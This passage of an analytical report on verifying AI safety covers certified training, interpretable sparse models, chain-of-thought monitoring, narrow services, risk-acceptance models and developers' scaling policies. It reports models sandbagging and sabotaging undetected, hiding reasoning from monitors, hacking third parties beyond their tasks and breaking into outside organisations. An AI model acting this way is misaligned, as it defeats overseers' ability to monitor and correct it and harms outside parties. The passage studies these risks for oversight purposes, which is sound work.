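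Progress since then seems to have been gradual. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a network to imitate another network that resists attacks in tests but has no certificate. The paper describes its gains, which require extra computation, as in line with the best earlier advances. The networks are still small. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the field's standard design has seven layers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 chips per machine to complete its proofs for images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

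Certified training also requires the developer to state the desired property mathematically before training starts. That is easy for small changes in colour but not for manipulation, so certified training would still face this problem even at a much larger scale.

### Models that people can read

Someone who can read how a system works may notice a fault that nobody thought to rule out, so inspection does not require a complete specification. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable systems in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

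Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. With the three-rule model, a defendant can check whether the court has the right number of offences, and a critic can see how age and sex affect the prediction. Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability rarely conflict when the data consist of meaningful facts like these.

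Predicting text is harder, because nobody has a short list of facts that determine the next word. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models interpretable by forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest of these OpenAI models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a researcher to trace.

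The team trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention step later copies that information to the end of the text. Disabling a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, while disabling everything else barely affected it.

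Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. A model that had to close nested lists estimated the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to write one closing bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

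But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. Automation may help, since *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of sparse models' nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

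A limit on training compute would especially restrict sparse models designed to be readable. If the same compute penalty applied at GPT-2's scale, a sparse model as capable as GPT-2 would take between 2 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The upper end is twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To encourage readable models, a treaty would have to make an exception for them.

Gao and colleagues suggest applying the method with less compute by training a sparse model to match an ordinary one on a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests. The ordinary model would stay in use, and researchers would use the sparse one to help explain it.

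### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin objects to explaining complex models in this way. She argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users may not know which cases those are.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns part of this into what he calls the complexity gap theorem. He treats both the model and its explanation as functions that give an output for every input, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Under the theorem, an explanation that is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must disagree with it on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and the short program for the explanation would also compute the model.

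The theorem is correct, but its assumptions leave a lot of room:

- The complexity belongs to the behaviour, not to the network. If a network with a billion weights shuts the valve exactly when the reading is above 8 bar, that rule is a perfect explanation of what it does.
- Nobody can prove that a particular large model has no short program, because of Chaitin's limit on proving complexity. It is plausible for a language model that has memorised a great many facts.
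- An explanation has to predict every output. "The valve is shut because the sensor reads 9 bar" does not attempt this, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.
- The disagreement may concern a single input that never occurs.

*The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter post on Rao's paper, illustrates the last point with a model that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation of the model could be right for every real eye and wrong only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. The post adds that the explanation could fail on inputs from a new group of patients or an adversary.

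Rao makes two stronger claims that would close this gap, but neither holds. The first is that a simpler explanation has some average error even if only certain inputs ever occur. But a valve controller might follow the 8-bar rule for every reading its sensor can produce and behave erratically for all others, so the rule would never be wrong in use. The second is that, for a function with no pattern, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that lists 60% of the outputs and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20%.

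Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the model's predictions. Ignoring small terms, their inequality is

log-perplexity + length of a perfect explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

with all three measured in the same units and averaged over inputs. Someone who has a perfect explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to write the correct output in a compressed code, which is shorter the better the model predicts. The explanation and the code together describe the output, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. A model that predicts complex outputs well must therefore have a long explanation.

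When applied to a single answer, the inequality can't require an explanation longer than the answer. A one-page answer is a complete description of itself, so its complexity is at most about a page. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This advice is sensible, and it still allows for the sparse models that Gao and colleagues want to use to study deception.

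### Keeping the reasoning in text

A monitor may not need to understand a model's weights if the model has to write down its plans. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that current models have to do this for sufficiently hard tasks. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers, and it can return to the bottom only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A model with 100 layers can therefore take only about 100 steps in a row without writing anything. Longer reasoning has to pass through text, which is usually understandable because models learn from human writing.

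On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" when about to misbehave. The researchers warn that developers could lose this advantage by training the written reasoning to look good, since it might then reflect less of how the model reaches its decisions.

A change of architecture could also let a model reason for longer without writing anything readable. In a *looped transformer*, a block of layers runs several times, each time on its own previous output, before the model writes anything. If 20 of a model's 100 layers form a block that runs ten times, the model can take 280 steps in a row without writing, instead of 100. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring the longest computation that an architecture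 allows without readable intermediate steps. Developers can estimate this length from the design, so a rule could limit it before anyone trains the model.

Developers use loops to save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer who avoids loops might need two to ten times as much. OpenAI used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Pachocki said the company had limited their use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

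OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra also seems better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But this drop is harder to interpret because Astra is also better at avoiding flags when instructed to.

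One test asks models to change their written reasoning in a specified way, such as avoiding a certain word. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had previously found the low scores reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which GPT-5.2 detected that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times. In that study, reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold.

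Newer research suggests the opposite. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their chain of thought, as can training on text that other models wrote. It also finds that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. If so, ordinary improvements in pretraining cause some of the loss of monitorability, and a ban on looped transformers would slow that loss but not stop it. These measurements are indirect, however, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the research.

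A deeper objection is that readable reasoning may not be the reasoning that determines what a model does. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time.

Korbak and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a monitor does not need a complete account. A model can use a hint without writing about it because doing so takes little reasoning, but it would need written reasoning to work out a complicated plan to escape detection. This argument gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and colleagues estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, if trends continue, models could do 25-minute tasks without written reasoning by 2030. Some of Astra's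 successful simulated attacks already contained no written reasoning, only commands to its tools. A monitor can still read the commands, but they reveal less about what the model is trying to do.

Developers could regain some ability to monitor a system by using a smaller model that writes out its reasoning at length. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that such a model can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model needs more computing power to do the same work.

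### Narrow services

The designs described so far restrict how a system works internally. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed restricting what each system does instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a large collection of specialised services could do everything people want from a general agent, including developing new services. Each service would have a bounded task and limited time and resources. A gas company might use one system to forecast demand, another to detect leaks and a third to draft repair schedules, with an engineer deciding what to carry out.

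This makes checking easier because each task has its own specification. The company can compare the forecasts with what customers actually used, and a leak detector with no connection to the valves can't open them.

Giving a general model a narrow instruction does not offer the same protection as building a narrow system. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra hacking tasks in a simulation where it could not reach any real system. In 29.2% of runs it completed an attack on third parties outside its task, Financial Express reports, and its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits. More explicit limits reduced this behaviour substantially. With a forecasting system that cannot write attack code, protection against such attacks would not depend on how the limits were worded.

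Nobody has a good measure of how much less useful the restriction makes AI systems. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems which act for themselves would outcompete those that only advise people, and Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), doubted that separate services could keep up with a unified agent. Companies have since favoured general models, using the same one to translate, write code and answer medical questions, partly because training on one kind of text helps with others. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler adapted the idea by giving general models separate roles, such as proposing plans and criticising them, while people make the decisions. This keeps the benefits of broad training, but the limits then depend on how people connect the models instead of on what each model can do.

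Narrow parts can also combine into a system that nobody has checked. Suppose a valve controller opens the valve at 7.9 bar, which its specification allows, and a pump controller then raises the pressure to 9 bar before the next reading. Both controllers have met their specifications, but gas is flowing at a forbidden pressure.

Engineers deal with this by writing specifications for the connections between parts. If the pump controller guarantees that pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar between readings, and the valve controller opens only at 7.5 bar or below, the combination is safe. The method works when parts exchange a few well-defined quantities, but much less well when they exchange free text, because one language model can pass another almost any instruction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a test in which teams of the company's strongest models try to communicate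 with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A company that relies on separate services needs this kind of test, and should also prefer short, structured messages to conversations between models.

### Competing with unrestricted systems

How much ground a developer would lose to unrestricted rivals depends on the size of the penalty. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, with compute needs halving about every eight months, each penalty corresponds to a delay:

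| Restriction | Extra compute | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| No looped transformers | 2 to 10 times | 8 to 27 months |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times | 4.4 to 6.6 years |

The comparison is rough, because Ho and colleagues studied training, while much of the saving from loops comes when people use the model. It also assumes that restricted designs improve as fast as others. Still, it suggests that a country 6 to 12 months ahead could perhaps give up loops and keep its lead if the saving is near the low end, but would lose its lead if it made its leading models sparse.

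A single company has less room to limit the form of its own systems, since its closest competitors are usually only a few months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made this point to Pachocki about looped transformers, saying that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He wants an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that each company publish which architectures it thinks would reduce monitorability, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. This would let outsiders notice when a company changed its policy, though it would not bind anyone.

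Restrictions on form can apply to particular uses, which makes some of them much easier to adopt than a general ceiling. A court system can require readable models for bail decisions without asking chatbot companies to change anything, and if Rudin is right about that kind of data, the court system would lose little or no accuracy. Applying the same requirement to general coding agents would, for now, rule them out.

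## Deploying systems whose safety is not verified

Companies already sell general coding agents that nobody can verify, so their developers have accepted what Yao calls blind risk. A gas company that installs the valve controller without asking how it might fail is ignoring the risk rather than accepting it. If it has records showing that 20 of 100,000 identical controllers failed over ten years, it is accepting a risk of known size, about one failure per 50,000 controller-years, and can buy insurance.

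Accepting an *unverified* risk lies somewhere in between. The company has some evidence, such as a thousand clean trials, and knows that the evidence could be misleading. It installs the controller anyway because it thinks the benefits are large enough.

### What other industries accept

Aircraft regulators require that any one kind of failure that could destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that tenth equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours.

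No manufacturer can test this directly, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Engineers calculate the rate instead. If three independent pumps each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation doesn't work for software, because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Regulators therefore set no numerical failure rate for software and instead require a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of an error get worse. So even aviation accepts some risks that nobody has measured, but it has decades of flights to show that the process usually works.

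The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Operators estimate their rate with a model that combines the failure rates of pumps and valves with rates of human error. The actual rate worldwide has been higher, at about one case per 4,000 years. Power reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is unfair to newer designs, but Fukushima shows how such a model can go wrong, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors.

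Drug regulators accept more uncertainty. They often approve a medicine after trials on a few thousand patients, which is too few to reveal rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval, though this can be slow. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. Tens of millions of people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

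AI developers have less information for judging risk than any of these industries. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear risk assessment concentrates on damage to the reactor core, while drug trials measure effects that researchers define in advance. The possible harms from AI are much broader and vaguer, and nobody has statistics on the worst of them. AI developers are in a position most like that of drug companies, except that patients can refuse a drug and its side effects don't spread to other people.

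Those who would deploy unverified systems give four main reasons: waiting would deprive the world of large benefits, rivals would not wait, some dangers show up only in use, and society can absorb and correct most of the harm.

### How much risk could wealth justify?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones models the first of these reasons in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

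In Jones's simple model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Jones says his figures for the risk are "completely made up". Standard estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. The average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.

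Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk to life, which is worth v times consumption. The gain and the risk balance when v is 10. Today v is 6, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. But v rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them, and society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Writing c for consumption as a multiple of today's level, the results are:

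- **γ = 1.** Here v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c = e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^−0.4, or 33%.
- **γ = 2.** Here v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.
- **γ = 3.** Here v = 6.5c² − 0.5, which reaches 10 when c is 1.27. That takes 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

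The large drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 occurs because γ = 2 limits how good consumption can make life. In the model, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 7 if consumption is infinite. A society that would otherwise stay as it is should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in return for infinite consumption. In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

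The fuller model treats extinction as a one-off risk that society runs when it adopts the AI. The largest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows the results if AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When γ is 2 or 3, the longer life expectancy matters far more than wealth, because extra years of life do not lose value in the model as extra consumption does.

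Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Without the medical benefits, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases, because extinction would prevent all future generations from living. With the medical benefits, it can exceed 90%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

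The model's biggest weakness for deciding about unverified systems is that users must supply their own estimate of the risk. If the annual risk in the simple model is 2% instead of 1%, the AI is worth running only while v is below 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start running it, whatever γ is. With γ = 1, one extra percentage point of risk therefore changes the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all. By the rule of three, showing that the annual risk is below 1% would take about 300 years without an extinction.

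One can still do the calculation when the risk is uncertain. Someone who thinks that risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely should, with γ = 1, run the AI for about seven and a half years. But the result depends on the assumption that they are equally likely, which nobody can check.

### Surgery for a dying patient

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of AI widely known, makes a more radical argument centred on the longer lives in Jones's last column. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette because everyone now alive will die fairly soon without some medical breakthrough.

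Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the figure would be 33%.

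The 97% is a break-even point for average lifespan, not a risk that Bostrom recommends. It also depends heavily on how people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a rate he uses in later models, the break-even point falls to about 44%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing an additional year less when they already expect many. But applied to undiscounted years, his setting still describes someone who would accept a coin flip between dying now and living 2.6 times as long, which I suspect many people would refuse.

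In his more detailed models, the best strategy is generally to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that its calculations leave out most moral and practical problems and that people would cite them in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view.

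Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now, so his most important omission is the loss of all future generations. His 2003 work showed that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The surgery analogy obscures this difference, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

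Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject calculations of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a probability must rest on either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably quantify the benefits society would lose by restricting AI either.

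Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether the real risk from misaligned AI is zero. But the comparison also gives a reason to wait, because astronomers could keep observing without making the asteroid more dangerous, whereas AI companies are building more capable systems while the research continues.

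Supporters of estimates can reply that a company that releases an AI model is acting as though the risk is small enough, whether or not it names a probability. Jones doesn't claim to know the right number. He uses his model to find out which assumptions matter, and I think that is the right use for it, though it can't show that a particular release is acceptable. If γ is 2, for example, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%, so nobody who accepts that value can argue that enough wealth makes almost any risk worthwhile.

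### If rivals go ahead anyway

A company might accept that the risk is too high for the world and still think it should continue developing AI. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 3.9% per year. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.0%. But if its departure leads the other three to take less care, and each one's risk rises by more than a third, the total will be higher than if it had stayed.

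Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But it says that this situation had not yet arisen when Anthropic published the policy in February.

Nobody has good evidence on how much one company's departure would change the others' behaviour, and each company has an obvious interest in believing that its presence makes the world safer. All four could make the same argument, and if they did, none would stop, even if each would prefer that they all stopped. The argument therefore supports binding rules for the whole industry at least as strongly as it supports going ahead, and Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether developers'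 safety arguments are adequate.

Sharing better safety methods may not always reduce the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that it is rational for selfish actors to accept more. A safety method that lowered the risk from prohibitive to high could therefore persuade a reckless developer to deploy.

### Learning from use

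Some faults become visible only when many people use a system for purposes its developer didn't expect. Karnofsky applies this reasoning to the rules for managing AI risk as well as to the models. To judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a company would ideally know which weapons and steps the AI could help with, and how much it would help each kind of attacker. Researchers may not be able to answer these questions until systems that clearly pose the danger exist.

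Risk management could take decades to mature, so Karnofsky thinks stopping AI development until then is unrealistic, but he also opposes leaving AI without rules in the meantime. He wants companies to publish rough commitments early and improve them quickly, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics should worry less about the commitments' initial lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise them and whether they resolve open questions.

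Lessons learned from using a system may come too late. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A gas company can go back to manual operation if something goes wrong while it is trying the valve controller at one station, but not after it has installed controllers at every station and dismissed the operators.

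One response is to deploy in stages and keep the old method available. This can work when a company runs a model on its own computers, because it can cut off access within minutes. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw once hospitals or banks rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to proceed in stages anyway, since a system would have to succeed at less important tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. The incidents of 2026 show that this caution can fail to protect organisations that had not chosen to adopt the system. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures from July to September by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had hacked outside organisations, in several cases during tests.

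### What society can absorb

The same incidents also offer some support for relying on recovery. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents about a week before OpenAI announced it, and the company survived. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They think precautionary restrictions suit AI badly because risks are hard to establish before deployment.

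In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws at a scale no unaided person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. People planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can make attacks harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA. By contrast, withholding a powerful model from the public delays access to its capabilities by a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up.

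Their essay also contains a good argument against deploying too quickly. They concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They say resilience has been neglected largely because the US government struggles to make and carry out ordinary policy. But if society has not yet built its defences, it can't rely on them to make today's releases acceptable. A delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

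Resilience also requires survivors who can recover from the harm. A company can restore its files after a hack, but society can't undo the release of a deadly new pathogen or its own extinction. Jones cites a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that slower adoption can be best when a technology's harms are partly irreversible. Waiting preserves the option of adopting the technology later, which a catastrophe could eliminate.

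Bostrom replies that waiting does irreversible harm too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. He also fears that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. These harms are serious, and the deaths can't be undone, but the survivors can still decide that the delay was a mistake and end it.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Most people exposed to a catastrophe caused by AI would have had no say in the decision to release the system, whereas airline passengers choose to fly and patients can refuse a drug. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough", just as food and drug producers can't be the only judges of their own products' safety. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set AI risk thresholds,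 with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty.

Asking for everyone's consent would not work, because people have good reasons to want different levels of risk. In Jones's simple model with γ = 2 and a 1% annual risk, someone who consumes twice the US average has a v of 13 and should oppose running the AI even for a year, while someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and should favour it. Bostrom adds that old and seriously ill people have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait, and they haven't consented to a delay either.

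In a related objection to restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that releases a potentially catastrophic model also acts on a controversial belief, that the model is safe enough, and other people bear much of the risk. Neither objection justifies leaving that decision to the company. When people disagree about a shared risk, an accountable public body usually sets the limit, as aviation regulators do for people who live under flight paths.

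### How developers decide

AI companies still mostly set their own limits. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was widely understood as a promise to pause if the company couldn't keep the risk from its own models acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains such a promise. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In regular risk reports, Anthropic now explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

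*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' protections that are more effective than its own and cost about the same.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite takes significant responsibility for the change and says people easily got the impression that the old policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the policy replied that the old text clearly presented the commitment as unconditional, and that the change was therefore "massive". Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause, and Amodei wrote in November that it would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. But outsiders can't hold a company to a pause that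 it is free to make but hasn't promised. Anthropic dropped the promise because of a forecast of what competitors would do, not because of new evidence that its models were safe.

The policy does well on Karnofsky's test of frequent revision, since version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was the ninth in under three years. But frequent revision doesn't ensure that a policy gets stricter. Anthropic's record of the changes shows that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

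One of the policy's thresholds may soon matter. In version 3.0, it applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025, but that estimate uses a different baseline and covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, crossing it would call for closer monitoring of AI development and an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but would not require a pause.

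OpenAI relied on limiting access when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. One example of this level in the framework's 2025 version is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI judged that these safeguards would hold, not that the model was harmless without them. If someone got around the refusals or stole the weights, that reason for releasing the model would no longer apply.

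Restricting access helps less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because even a trustworthy user can't be sure of controlling it. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, addresses this kind of danger and rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's policy lists the evidence that should support such a rating: tests of whether a model could carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, signs of whether it tends to deceive people, and the strength of the company's monitoring and access controls. Weighing such evidence takes a good deal of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had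 not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A rating of "low" is also difficult to prove wrong. People could compare the nuclear benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years with actual accidents. Anthropic could similarly state how many serious unauthorised actions it expects per million agent tasks, then publish the number it finds. This would show whether the company's judgement is reliable on smaller failures, though it wouldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

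## Testing as a substitute for proof

A company can estimate how many serious unauthorised actions its agents take per million tasks by running a few million tasks and counting. Counting is much less practical for failures that must almost never happen. Under the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure, or about 95 years at one trial per second.

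Using more computers helps when each trial is short. A thousand computers could run the valve controller's software on three billion readings in 35 days. But aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, and an hour of realistic operation usually takes an hour to test.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

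A company that ran a million copies of a language model at once could collect ten billion hours of testing in 14 months, but it would have to give each copy realistic work and notice every failure. If people spent a minute checking each of three billion answers, the job would take about 25,000 working years. An automated grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it catches 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate that a clean record of n trials supports rises from 3/n to 5/n. A clean record puts no limit on the rate of any kind of failure the grader never catches.

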